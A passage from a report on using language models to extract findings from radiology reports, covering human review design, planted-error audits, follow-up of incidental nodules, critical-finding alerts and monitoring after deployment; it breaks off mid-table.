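In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used language models to check 1,000 real reports from an American hospital database for errors. With a single prompt, the model flagged 192 reports, of which only 12 contained a real error. They then split the task into three passes. A small model removed irrelevant text, a larger one listed possible errors, and a final pass rechecked each of these and dropped the ones that were acceptable in normal practice. The three-pass version flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained a real error, a precision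 of 15.9%.

On two public collections of chest X-ray reports, the system's precision, the share of flagged reports that contained real errors, was 13.3% and 10.5%. Each figure is based on two real errors, among about 15 flagged reports in one collection and 19 in the other, so both are very uncertain. People read only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the system missed is unknown.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, tested a prompt that takes a model through a radiologist's usual checks step by step. Three-quarters of their 1,200 test reports contained errors, so they also calculated what would happen at more realistic rates, assuming a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. These are the results per 1,000 reports:

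| Reports with an error | Flagged | Real errors flagged | False flags | Errors missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 103 | 15 | 88 | 5 | 14.5% |
| 10% | 156 | 75 | 81 | 25 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 222 | 150 | 72 | 50 | 67.6% |

At the lowest rate, a reviewer who does everything right dismisses 88 of 103 flags. Dismissal can become a habit, and the reviewer may then dismiss a real error. Li and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms can dull radiologists' attention, and they want a radiologist to judge every flagged item. That is sensible, but this review would miss the five reports that the model didn't flag.

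The third pass halved the queue, which probably improves the quality of review as well as saving time. Kim and colleagues built a screen that lets reviewers accept or reject each flag with one click. For critical findings, making rejection slightly slower would be safer, for example by asking the reviewer to select the sentence that shows the flag is wrong.

### What the reviewer sees

Screen layout affects which errors a reviewer can find. Suppose the model wrongly records two findings from the invented chest CT report, marking the possible pulmonary embolism as "absent" and the 7 mm lung nodule as "not mentioned".

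| Review design | Embolism recorded as "absent" | Nodule recorded as "not mentioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a pre-filled record beside the full report | The reviewer has to find the sentence | The reviewer has to read the whole report |
| Check only a highlighted passage | The words "cannot exclude" are in plain view | The screen has nothing to highlight |
| Read the report and record the findings before seeing the output | Software shows the difference | Software shows the difference |

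Correcting a pre-filled record is the most common review design and the easiest to do badly. The reviewer tends to go down the list of fields and look for each value in the report. This works for values that are present, but confirming "not mentioned" requires reading the whole report. When a schema has 185 fields and most are empty, hardly any reviewer will do that for each empty field.

Highlighting the passage behind each value makes checking much faster. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A ten-word quotation from the report meets that condition fairly well.

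Showing reviewers the source text can still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. The researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. In extraction, the risk is a passage that seems to confirm a wrong value. If the record wrongly gives the width of the aorta as 38 mm and the screen highlights "4.2 × 3.8 cm", a hurried reviewer may see the 3.8 and approve the record.

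Highlighted passages can't reveal omissions, because the model highlights only text that it used. Highlighting may even make omissions harder to find by drawing attention away from the rest of the report. Language models also struggle to detect omissions when they check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked models to score such notes with and without a planted error. The models gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where 50% is no better than guessing. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. People may not share this weakness, since the paper also cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions about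 as often as other errors. However, reviewers can't find an omission if the screen hides the sentence that the model ignored.

The models did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A human reviewer can likewise go through the report finding by finding and tick each one off in the record. Software could help by greying out every phrase in the report that the record already quotes. In the invented report, "a 7 mm solid nodule in the right middle lobe" would then stand out.

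Another option is to show the reviewer a list of possible omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that does this for AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors each judged the system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of the 250 suggestions meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. A list with that many real omissions should hold a reviewer's attention better than a queue in which six out of seven flags are false. The doctors' disagreement is less of a problem in extraction, because the schema already specifies which findings matter.

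The third design, in which the reviewer reads the report before seeing the model's output, is the safest against omissions. *Trusting the Tool* notes that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing wrong advice. The software should therefore save the reviewer's original entries, and a second person should settle any difference over a critical finding. Because this amounts to extracting the data by hand and using the model as a second reader, it is practical for a hospital only on a sample of reports or a few high-risk fields.

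Warnings about individual values can help with any of these designs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on ratings from three other models. The doctors who saw these scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For extraction, empty fields would need ratings too. If all the models had missed the same finding, a green rating on the empty field could make the reviewer less careful.

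### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Staff take records they have already verified, delete a finding or change a value, and put the altered records in the ordinary review queue. The catch rate is the share of these errors that reviewers correct. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which records are tests. The software must block test records from reaching any clinic or registry.

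The planted errors need to resemble real ones, so it is best to take them from errors found in earlier audits. When staff delete a finding, they also have to remove every other mention of it. If the nodule is gone but the record still recommends a CT "to follow up the nodule", the test is too easy. Fox and colleagues had this problem with clinical notes, where 32% of facts appeared in more than one place.

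Planting many errors at once makes reviewers more alert and inflates the measured catch rate. At one planted error per 100 reviewed records, a hospital needs 10,000 records to test 100 errors. A team that reads 225 reports a day, as in the previous section's example, would take about 44 working days. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted omissions, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. False entries need a separate count because reviewers may be much better at finding them than omissions.

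The result shows how many findings the whole process still loses. In that example, the hospital had 5,000 critical findings a year. The model omitted 250, and about 130 of those reached a reviewer through the keyword search, second model or audit. Reviewers can also lose findings that the model extracted correctly, by dismissing them as false alarms. Suppose they catch 70% of the omissions that reach them and wrongly dismiss 1% of the 4,750 correct findings:

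| | Findings lost per year |
|---|---|
| Omissions that never reach a reviewer | 120 |
| Omissions that a reviewer overlooks (30% of 130) | 39 |
| Correct findings that a reviewer dismisses (1% of 4,750) | 48 |
| **Total** | **207** |

With perfect reviewers, the total would be 120. If radiologists also telephone about critical findings and 5% of the calls fail, both safeguards would miss about ten patients a year, compared with six if the reviewers were perfect. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% would save 26 findings, fewer than the reviewers lose by wrongly dismissing flags. Having a second person reread a sample of dismissed flags is therefore worthwhile, though most hospitals would probably not think to do it.

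### Who can review what

Catching many extraction errors takes careful reading more than medical training. The research assistant in the endometriosis study, for example, made few mistakes, and most of those were clerical. A clinical coder, who translates medical records into standard codes, can check dates, measurements, sides of the body and plainly stated findings. A technologist, who operates the scanner, can also recognise a wrong scan type or a misread technical limitation. A nurse who runs a follow-up clinic is well placed to check recommendations and whether somebody has already arranged the next scan.

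Whether hedged wording such as "may represent early infection" counts as pneumonia is a medical question unless the hospital has written a rule for it, and less experienced people are more likely to defer to the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias at the higher of two training levels, but it tested only 20 trainee doctors.

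A coder or nurse should be able to pass a record to a radiologist without justifying it. Contradictions within a report have to go to a radiologist anyway. Job titles are at best a rough guide to who will catch errors, and a hospital that plants test errors can use each group's results to decide which fields it reviews. For example, a coder who catches 90% of omitted fractures would be a better reviewer for that field than a radiologist who catches 60% while reviewing between other tasks.

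### Whether review only moves the blame

Critics argue that human oversight is often nominal. They say that a reviewer with hundreds of records and a few seconds for each will approve nearly all of them, and that the hospital can then blame the reviewer when an omission harms a patient. The trial in Pakistan supports part of this argument. Doctors with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice, so telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

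But *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of a model's responses, and in which the model and cardiologist together made fewer errors. The 6.5% excludes anything the cardiologists overlooked, and invented content is easier to spot than an omission. Even so, the trial and the gains in the eye clinic study are evidence that human review is not always a formality.

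How well reviewers catch errors depends mostly on conditions that the hospital controls. Reviewers need the full report, enough time to read it and the authority to hold a record back. Two minutes per report is realistic for a short schema, but 20 seconds is too short. Managers, not individual reviewers, should be accountable for the measured catch rate, whoever is legally liable. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch hardly any omissions, and the hospital can't give them more time, it should stop calling the records reviewed so that the people who use them at least know to check the reports themselves.

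## Critical and incidental findings that need action

A correctly extracted finding helps the patient only if someone acts on it. Extraction is one of several steps, and patients can drop out at any of them. The treating doctor has to hear about a brain bleed within minutes. A patient with a lung nodule may need a follow-up scan in a year, and by then may have moved or changed doctors.

### From the signed report to the patient

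In the invented chest CT example, once the radiologist signs the report, the model has to extract the 7 mm nodule, and the software has to classify it as needing attention within months, not minutes. The nodule then goes on a worklist. A coordinator reads the report, confirms that it describes the nodule and checks whether anyone has already arranged a follow-up scan. If nobody has, the coordinator notifies the patient's doctor, who has to acknowledge the message and order the scan. The patient then has to attend the appointment.

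Suppose 1,000 patients have a nodule like this, and each step works fairly well. The success rates here are assumptions.

| Step | Success rate | Patients lost | Patients left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extracts the nodule and classifies it correctly | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| Coordinator confirms it and notifies the doctor | 97% | 28 | 922 |
| Doctor acknowledges the message and orders a scan | 90% | 93 | 829 |
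| Patient has the scan | 80% | 166 | 663 |

Each rate applies only to patients who completed the previous step, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 66%. About a third of the patients never have the scan, although no single step loses more than 20% of the patients who reach it.

A perfect model would get only 35 more of these patients to a scan. Raising attendance from 80% to 90% would get 83 more, so this hospital might do better to spend on reminders than on a better model. The priorities would change if the model extracted only 75% of nodules, about the rate at which GPT-OSS-120B found metastasis sites in Basel, because extraction would then lose 250 patients, more than any later step.

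In practice, the later steps often go worse than this. In *Closing the loop on incidental imaging findings*, Carey quotes the radiologist Ryan Loftus, who says that 28% to 77% of incidental findings get followed up. *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway* cites a study in which fewer than a third of emergency patients with lung nodules received the follow-up that guidelines recommend.

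It can be hard to tell whether follow-up took place. A chest CT six months later may be the follow-up scan, or a doctor may have ordered it for another reason. *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) treats identifying follow-up as a separate extraction task and describes 6,393 reports from 586 patients, labelled by hand for follow-up status. Wrongly recording a nodule as followed up can be as harmful as missing it in the first place, because the system will then take the patient off the worklist.

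### New, known or uncertain

For a critical finding, the software also has to determine whether to interrupt a doctor. A blood clot in the lung that nobody knew about is an emergency, but an alert is a nuisance if the ward has already been treating the clot for a week.

Talati, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose models can sort critical findings into three categories, in *Out-of-the-Box Large Language Models for Detecting and Classifying Critical Findings*. They used GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on reports from an intensive care database in Boston. Carey defines the categories in *General-purpose LLMs can be used to track true critical findings*. A "true" critical finding is new or has worsened since the last scan, a known or expected one is unchanged or improving, and an equivocal one is suspected but not certain.

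The researchers first tried several prompts on 50 reports. Some prompts had no examples, some had one to five fixed examples, and some had five examples that the software picked for their similarity to the report. Five fixed examples worked best for new findings, while similar examples had a slight advantage for known ones. These comparisons relied on automatic scores, some of which mainly measure overlap in wording, so they are a rough guide. The final prompt used five fixed examples, with these results on a separate set of reports:

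| Type of critical finding | GPT-4 sensitivity | GPT-4 precision | Mistral-7B sensitivity | Mistral-7B precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or worse | 86.9% | 90.1% | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Known or expected | 85.0% | 80.9% | 70.0% | 34.1% |
| Equivocal | 94.3% | 80.5% | 74.3% | 41.3% |

The percentages for GPT-4 are consistent with it identifying 73 of 84 new findings and missing about one in eight. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 78% and 93%. GPT-4 may have listed some of the missed findings in the wrong category, but a system that sends alerts only for new findings still wouldn't notify the doctor about them. GPT-4 did better on 180 chest X-ray reports from Stanford, where it identified 98.3% of new findings with a precision of 82.6%.

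Real performance may be worse, because the researchers used a keyword search to find reports for the main test, which favours plainly worded findings. But both models are now old, and current ones may do better. Commercial services may also refuse to process some reports. A content filter blocked two of the 125 test reports, and the researchers left them out of the results. In a hospital, those two reports would need to go straight to a person.

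Even a better model won't always be able to tell new findings from known ones, because the report often lacks the information needed. The radiologist may write "small right pneumothorax" without mentioning that a surgeon operated on that lung yesterday. The comparison section may list no earlier scans because the patient had them at another hospital. Even when the radiologist writes "unchanged", nobody may be dealing with the finding. If nobody read February's report, the patient's doctor still doesn't know about a nodule that is unchanged since then.

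Talati and colleagues want future systems to draw on the health record, which would help show whether a critical finding is already known. An operation note could explain a pneumothorax, and a prescription for blood thinners would suggest that somebody knows about a clot, though the prescription might be for an irregular heartbeat. When the record leaves this unclear, it is safer to treat a critical finding as new and accept that some doctors will be told things they already know.

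### Follow-up programmes

Griffin Health, a community health system in Connecticut, uses extraction to follow up incidental lung nodules. TechTarget's *Griffin Health combines AI & navigation in lung nodule follow-up program* reports that Griffin performs more than 100,000 imaging studies a year and previously had no practical way to find patients with these nodules. Software from Inflo Health now searches the reports and produces a daily worklist.

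A navigator, a qualified radiologic technologist, then opens each patient's record to see whether follow-up has already happened. She can also look up care the patient received elsewhere in the state. If no follow-up is under way, she contacts the patient's primary care doctor's office, or the patient directly if they don't have one. Christine Cooper, the executive responsible, now advises other hospitals to involve primary care doctors before launch, which Griffin did not do.

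The navigator's check is a sensible way to handle known findings, and it removes false entries before they reach a doctor. It does not help patients whose nodules the software missed, because she works from the software's list. The programme is a useful model of how to organise the work, but TechTarget's article does not show whether it succeeds, because it gives no figures for the software's accuracy or for completed follow-up.

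Northwestern Medicine in Illinois has published numbers for an older system, which went live in December 2020. Northwestern Medicine's *Deep-Learning Natural Language Processing Tool Identifies Radiology Findings* describes how staff labelled thousands of reports by hand to train the system and had to run several models to stop it flagging stable nodules. According to Radiology Business, the system scans each report within three minutes of signing and alerts the doctor who ordered the examination. The doctor can use a link to order a suggested follow-up test or give a reason for not ordering it. The patient also receives a letter seven days later.

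Over 13 months, the system flagged 5% of more than 570,000 studies, or roughly 28,500, and nine in ten flags were correct. But doctors interacted with the system fewer than 5,000 times, and staff tracked just over 2,400 follow-ups to completion, about 8% of the flagged studies. The true completion rate was probably higher, because some follow-up scans weren't due until after the 13 months and some patients may have gone elsewhere. Still, extraction errors are far too few to explain the gap between flags and known completions.

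Since 2018, radiologists at Parkland Health in Dallas have been able to insert a template phrase that puts a patient on an outreach list. More recently, Parkland tested a Llama 3 model to find reports that need follow-up. Morton reports in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* that, in a sample of 10,000 reports, the phrase marked 83 that needed follow-up, whereas the model correctly flagged 513. The researchers then ran the model silently for three months on about 120,000 studies. It flagged 9,600, compared with 1,145 for the phrase.

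The model therefore flagged 8% of studies in the silent trial. Its accuracy in the earlier sample was 98.7%, or at most 130 errors, so it flagged no more than 6.4% of those reports even if every error was a false flag. Either the live reports contained more recommendations or the model made more false flags on them. The outreach list would grow from about 12 patients a day to more than 100, and a hospital would need to know which explanation is correct before hiring staff.

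Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* says the tool led to more scheduled scans. This claim is hard to reconcile with Morton's account, in which the trial did not affect clinical work and the researchers don't yet know whether the flags lead to completed imaging.

The best recent figures from live use come from *Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings* (2026), a conference abstract on five emergency departments. From July to September 2025, GPT-4o read the departments' radiology reports, and clinicians saw its output as they discharged patients or handed them over to a ward. The model flagged 4,972 visits, about 61 a day across all five sites.

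Clinicians marked 99.25% of the outputs they reviewed as accurate, but they ignored the output in 62.5% of visits. They documented telling the patient in 1,655 cases, a third of the flagged visits, though some may have told patients without recording it in the tool. The accuracy figure should also be read with caution, because clinicians chose which outputs to review and saw only findings that the model had extracted. The abstract does not report how many findings the model missed.

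### Whether follow-up improves

The most complete review of the evidence is Aunger, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*. They searched for studies of lung nodule follow-up in March 2024 and found 31 that measured results. Here are five of the programmes that tracked patients:

| Programme | Follow-up completed without it | Follow-up completed with it |
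|---|---|---|
| Software reads reports, finds overdue patients and generates letters | 21% | 37% |
| Software reads reports, with tracking and reminders (randomised trial) | 54% | 70% |
| Radiologists add tracking phrases, with a registry and reminders | 46% | 55% |
| Doctors agree a plan electronically, and three full-time staff monitor it | 65% | 84% |
| Radiologists enter a code, and a registry tracks due dates | 26% | 90% |

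Follow-up improved in all of the programmes, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Aunger and colleagues assessed 21 non-randomised studies for bias and rated 20 of them at serious or critical risk. Researchers also defined completed follow-up in different ways, which may be why follow-up in the first programme, even after it improved, was lower than in most of the others before they began.

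The randomised trial is the strongest evidence that a system which reads free text can help. The gain was about 16 percentage points (plausible range 4 to 27) over a comparison group whose patients received a single text message. The trial tested extraction and reminders together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

Completion rates can also be too high if a hospital calculates them only for patients on its tracking list, because this leaves out anyone the software missed. Suppose 84% of listed patients have their scan, but the list contains only 80% of the patients who need one. If none of the others are scanned, the true rate is 67%. A fair comparison requires people to read a sample of reports chosen regardless of whether the software flagged them.

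Extra notices to patients don't necessarily help either. In another randomised trial in the review, 53% of patients completed follow-up without one, compared with 60% after a phone call, 59% after a letter and 36% after a message on the hospital's online portal. It would be odd for a message to reduce follow-up, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But a hospital shouldn't assume that a patient who was sent a portal message knows about the nodule.

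Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found it harder than expected to decide which patients with incidental nodules needed follow-up. *Ambulatory Safety Nets to Reduce Missed and Delayed Diagnoses of Cancer* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how the hospital used language software to list these patients. Navigators then emailed each patient's doctor, with up to three monthly reminders. Staff couldn't judge whether a scan was necessary without knowing the patient's other risk factors, and some radiologists hadn't said when it should take place. The lung programme succeeded for 56.9% of patients, counting scans that were scheduled but had not yet happened.

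Identifying more patients with a disease does not necessarily improve their health, as a 2026 study of liver fat illustrates. *New Study Shows Benefits of AI Analysis for Ultrasound Reports* (Hall, 2026) describes an analysis of 28,795 ultrasound reports from 20,422 patients, using software from the company Briya. The researchers say the software identified 4,036 more patients with fatty liver disease. Of all the patients with the disease, 85% had it in an ultrasound report, 22% had a documented diagnosis and 7% had both.

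These shares add up to exactly 100% once the overlap is subtracted, so "all the patients" seems to mean everyone who appeared in either source. If so, 15% of the patients, about two-thirds of those diagnosed, had a diagnosis but no fatty liver in the extracted data. Another test may have revealed the disease in some of them, and the software may have missed it in others. Hall gives no accuracy figure for the extraction and doesn't say whether any patient received treatment as a result. The count of 4,036 patients comes from a vendor's product and remains unverified until someone checks a sample of the reports.

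### A brain bleed and a 5 mm nodule

A follow-up system can harm patients by missing findings or by sending too many alerts, and the right balance depends on the finding.

It makes sense to accept many false alarms for brain bleeds. A patient whose bleed goes unnoticed may die or be left disabled within hours, while a doctor can dismiss a false alert by reading one sentence of the report. If each check takes two minutes, 20 false alarms take 40 minutes of staff time, which most hospitals would gladly spend to catch one more bleed.

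An alert about a 5 mm lung nodule can do harm even when the extraction is correct. Aunger and colleagues note that up to 35% of people who undergo a CT scan have nodules, and only 3% to 5% of nodules turn out to be cancer. Yee, in *Task-specific LLMs more accurate than general ones for identifying ILNs*, gives 6 mm as the size at which a nodule requires a follow-up CT. Alerting doctors to every smaller nodule would lead to unnecessary scans and a lot of worry. Matthew Davenport, a radiologist cited by Carey, argues that detecting most incidental findings does not improve health. His example is thyroid cancer, whose recorded incidence in the US roughly tripled between 1975 and 2009, almost entirely because doctors diagnosed more slow-growing tumours that caused no symptoms.

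The hospital should therefore record the 5 mm nodule without sending an alert, and let the patient's doctor decide whether a scan is needed anyway, for example because the patient smokes heavily. Because alerts depend on size, if the model records an 8 mm nodule as 5 mm, the patient drops off the worklist just as if the model had missed the nodule. Nodules with no recorded size, or with several measurements in the report, should stay on the list until a person has read the report.

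Even well-chosen alerts can create a lot of work. Yee says in *Use ChatGPT-4 to extract additional imaging recs in radiology reports* that more than 10% of radiology reports recommend further imaging. At that rate, a hospital that produces 1,000 reports a day would have over 100 new recommendations to track daily. When radiologists at an American veterans' hospital began referring patients directly to a nodule team, the team's consultations rose from 5.5 to 93 a month, according to *Centralized Lung Nodule Management at A Veterans Hospital*. The team also had to review scans for about 132 patients each month. Missed scans fell rapidly after the team hired a navigator.

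False alarms are only part of why people ignore alerts. The emergency clinicians left most of GPT-4o's output unread, even though nearly everything they reviewed was accurate and each site had only about 12 flagged visits a day. They were busy discharging patients, and reviewing the output was optional. An incidental finding probably needs to go to someone whose job is to deal with it, as at Griffin.

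Urgent findings need a separate channel. If a doctor receives 30 messages about nodules for each one about a bleed, they may open the message about the bleed too late. The system can report nodules in a weekly list, but it should page or telephone the responsible doctor about a possible bleed and try someone else if that doctor doesn't answer within a few minutes.

### Keeping the phone call

Radiologists could start to rely on such alerts instead of phoning the ward, which would make a backup the only way urgent findings are communicated. Suppose a radiologist phones a ward about a bleed and the doctor says the alert arrived five minutes ago. After several such calls, the radiologist may reasonably conclude that phoning is a waste of time, at least on a busy night.

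In the previous section's example, extraction and review together missed 207 critical findings a year. Radiologists' phone calls caught all but about ten of these, because 5% of the calls failed. If radiologists stopped phoning in 30% of critical findings, the number missed would rise from about ten to about 69, and a dashboard that tracked only the software would not show the increase.

It is uncertain how often radiologists phone colleagues less once the software is in use. The accounts of the Griffin, Northwestern and Parkland programmes don't give the number of calls before and after. Experiments on automation bias make a decline plausible, but they measured whether people accepted wrong suggestions, not whether they stopped phoning colleagues. Parkland's experience with its template phrase shows that radiologists often skip an extra step when they are busy, but that was before the language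 model arrived, so trust in the model can't have been the cause.

The evidence is better for keeping a human channel alongside an automated one. *Comparison of Natural Language Processing and Manual Coding* tested an earlier language program on reports that might indicate lung cancer. The program identified 77.3% of the patients who needed tracking or further tests, the radiologists' own codes identified 51.5%, and the two together identified 92.3%. The combined figure would have been about 89% if their misses had been unrelated, so in this study the people and the program tended to miss different patients. Coding a report is different from making a phone call, but a hospital that had dropped the radiologists' codes because the program was more sensitive would have missed another 15% of the patients who needed follow-up.

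A call also does things that an alert can't. The radiologist can phone before finishing the report, while the software can't send an alert until the report is signed. The doctor who answers can say at once whether the bleed is new, which the report may not reveal, and can ask how large it is or whether the patient needs a surgeon. Both also know that the message has arrived, whereas a click on "acknowledge" doesn't show that anyone read the alert.

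For these reasons, the radiologist's call should remain the main way to communicate a critical finding, whether or not the law requires it. For incidental findings, the equivalent is a clear recommendation in the report. The Brigham team asks radiologists to state which scan the patient needs, when and why. This helps the patient's doctor if the software fails and makes the recommendation easier for the software to extract.

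Extraction can also help ensure that radiologists keep phoning about critical findings. Radiologists commonly record in the report whom they called and when, so the schema can include a field for the call. If a report describes a new brain bleed and the field is empty, the software can prompt the radiologist to confirm whether the call took place. The hospital can also count the critical findings with a documented call each month, and it should start before it switches on the alerts so that it can see whether the number begins to fall.

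## Checking the system after it goes live

A validated system can get worse even if nobody at the hospital changes it. The provider may replace the model, or the radiology department may redesign its report template, and the extracted records will look as tidy as before. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring after release to the routine quality control of scanners. Under its division of work, developers watch for drift in the model, and the organisations that adopt it watch for safety in daily use. For extraction, the hospital probably has to do more of the monitoring, because the vendor may never learn about a new template or a change in the patient population.

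### What can change, and what would show it

| What changes | Example | Signal to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A cloud provider replaces the model | Different answers on a fixed set of test reports |
| Prompt | A developer rewords the definition of a nodule | The same test set, and reviewers' correction rate for that field |
| Report template | A new heading confuses the software that cuts reports into sections | Share of empty fields, counted by template |
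| Dictation software | An update drops decimal points | Failed validity checks, such as an aorta 42 cm wide |
| Case mix | The hospital opens a stroke unit | Daily rate of each finding |
| Interface | Long reports arrive cut off | Reports received against reports signed, and average length |

Software can easily count most of these signals, but they are ambiguous. A rise in recorded bleeds may be due to more stroke patients or more false entries, and someone has to read some of the reports to find out which. The correction rate may fall because the model has improved or because reviewers have stopped looking carefully. Measuring how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch would help distinguish between these two explanations.

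Counting by report type is better because hospital-wide totals can hide a fault in one template. But more charts mean more false alarms. With the usual control limits, chance alone puts about 0.3% of readings out of range, so a hospital that charted 185 fields every week would get a false alarm about every other week. It makes sense to chart the critical fields and sample the rest.

### A control chart for brain bleeds

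A control chart plots a count over time against limits that chance would rarely cross. Suppose a hospital group performs 700 head CTs a week, and its system normally records a bleed in 5% of the reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar real figures. Fourteen American hospitals performed 29,766 head CTs in about ten months, and a commercial image-reading tool flagged 4.9% of them.

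The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average. With *n* reports a week and a normal rate of *p*:

limits = *np* ± 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = 35 ± 3√(700 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 35 ± 17

Staff investigate any week with fewer than 18 recorded bleeds or more than 52. The chart quickly reveals a broken system but is nearly useless for one that has become slightly worse:

| Fault | Bleeds recorded per week | Average wait for a low-count alarm |
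|---|---|---|
| The interface loses most of the text, and sensitivity falls from 95% to 38% | 14 | Just over a week |
| Sensitivity falls from 95% to 70% | 26 | About six months |
| Sensitivity falls from 95% to 90% | 33 | About 15 years |

In the last row, the model misses twice as many bleeds as before, but the weekly count falls by fewer than two, which is less than its normal variation of about six.

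Combining the weekly counts helps, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the group would need about 42,000 reports, or 60 weeks' worth. By then the system would have missed about 110 bleeds that it would previously have found. The calculation assumes that the true number of bleeds stays the same, but a mild winter with fewer falls on ice could cause the same drop.

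Staff can measure sensitivity more quickly by testing the system directly on reports they already know describe a bleed. They can find some of these through the radiologists' record of urgent phone calls, although it may favour clearly worded reports. About 150 such reports would be enough to detect the fall from 95% to 90% with the same probability. Collecting that many takes 15 weeks at ten a week, but nearly three years for a finding that turns up once a week. A hospital can't rely on monitoring to protect patients with rare findings, so it has to test every change beforehand and keep a second channel open.

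### Text that changes on the way

Some faults lie in the software that carries the text. In July 2017, a radiologist in Ireland noticed that the "less than" sign was missing from reports in the national imaging system, a fault unrelated to AI. Where a radiologist had reported "< 50%" narrowing of a neck artery, the doctor who opened the archived copy read "50%", which could have led to unnecessary surgery.

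*NIMIS '<' Symbol Incident* (2018), the final report from Ireland's health service, the HSE, counts 24,275 affected reports, or 0.24% of the total, at 33 sites and dating back to 2011. In 273 of them, there was no space between the "<" sign and the next letter, and the rest of the sentence disappeared along with the sign. A program had probably parsed the sign as the start of a formatting tag, as a web browser would.

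Radiologists and the other specialists who write these reports reviewed every affected one. For about a third, the review consisted of a letter stating that the missing sign could not have affected care. The reviewers referred 63 reports for a closer look. They found no patient who had come to harm, but one patient, whose report had lost part of a sentence, had missed a 12-month follow-up scan.

HSE attributes the lack of harm to the doctors' judgement and the other information they had about their patients. An extraction system has only the text, so if "nodule < 6 mm" arrived without the "<", it would record a 6 mm nodule and could put the patient on a follow-up list. Checking the model's quotations against the text would not catch the error, because the text it received contains "nodule 6 mm".

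A control chart would not have helped either, because the fault dated from the system's first year and there was no earlier, normal rate to compare with. Comparing the received reports with the copies in the radiology department's own system would have worked, since those copies were mostly correct. A hospital can run a similar check every night by sending an artificial report through the whole chain and comparing what arrives with what was sent. The report should contain every symbol and unit that radiologists use, and a long final paragraph to test whether the end gets cut off.

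Within four days of the radiologist reporting the problem, engineers had installed an interim fix that replaced the sign with the words "less than", and staff ran daily tests for new cases. Digital Health (2017) dates the public statement to 3 August. But the supplier, Change Healthcare, may have known about the flaw since January 2016. The Irish Times' *Software supplier said nothing about flaw for 18 months, says HSE* quotes a memo in which the health service's director general said so and added that the company had not told the service. A contract for extraction software should therefore oblige the vendor to disclose known faults, including those that other customers find.

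### Extraction as a yardstick for image-reading AI

Hospitals can also use extraction to check AI that reads scans. Cheuy, Na and colleagues warn in a Stanford policy brief that many of these tools run with little monitoring. Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said they did no monitoring, many because their projects were still at an early stage. A fairly common method among those interviewed was to compare the tool's results with radiologists' reports by hand. A language model can make this comparison for every scan. In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Li and colleagues (2024) used a small Llama model this way to check two commercial tools on nearly 24,000 scans.

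Radiology Partners, a group with practices across the US, routinely uses language models to monitor its AI tools. In Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*, Walter Wiggins, the group's director of clinical AI, says this monitoring runs in the background on all the AI tools the group has deployed. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has built a national registry, Assess-AI, on the same principle. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a commercial language model reads each anonymised report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reports a brain bleed. The registry then compares the answer with the image tool's result. ACR calls the answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them.

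Extraction errors can make a good image tool appear inaccurate. Suppose radiologists report a bleed in 500 of 10,000 head CTs, and the image tool flags 450 of those scans and 95 of the other 9,500. The extraction model finds 90% of the reported bleeds, and in the last row it also records a bleed in 2% of the reports that don't have one. Its errors are unrelated to the image tool's.

| Yardstick | "Bleeds" | Of these, flagged by the image tool | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
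|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every report | 500 | 450 | 90% | 83% |
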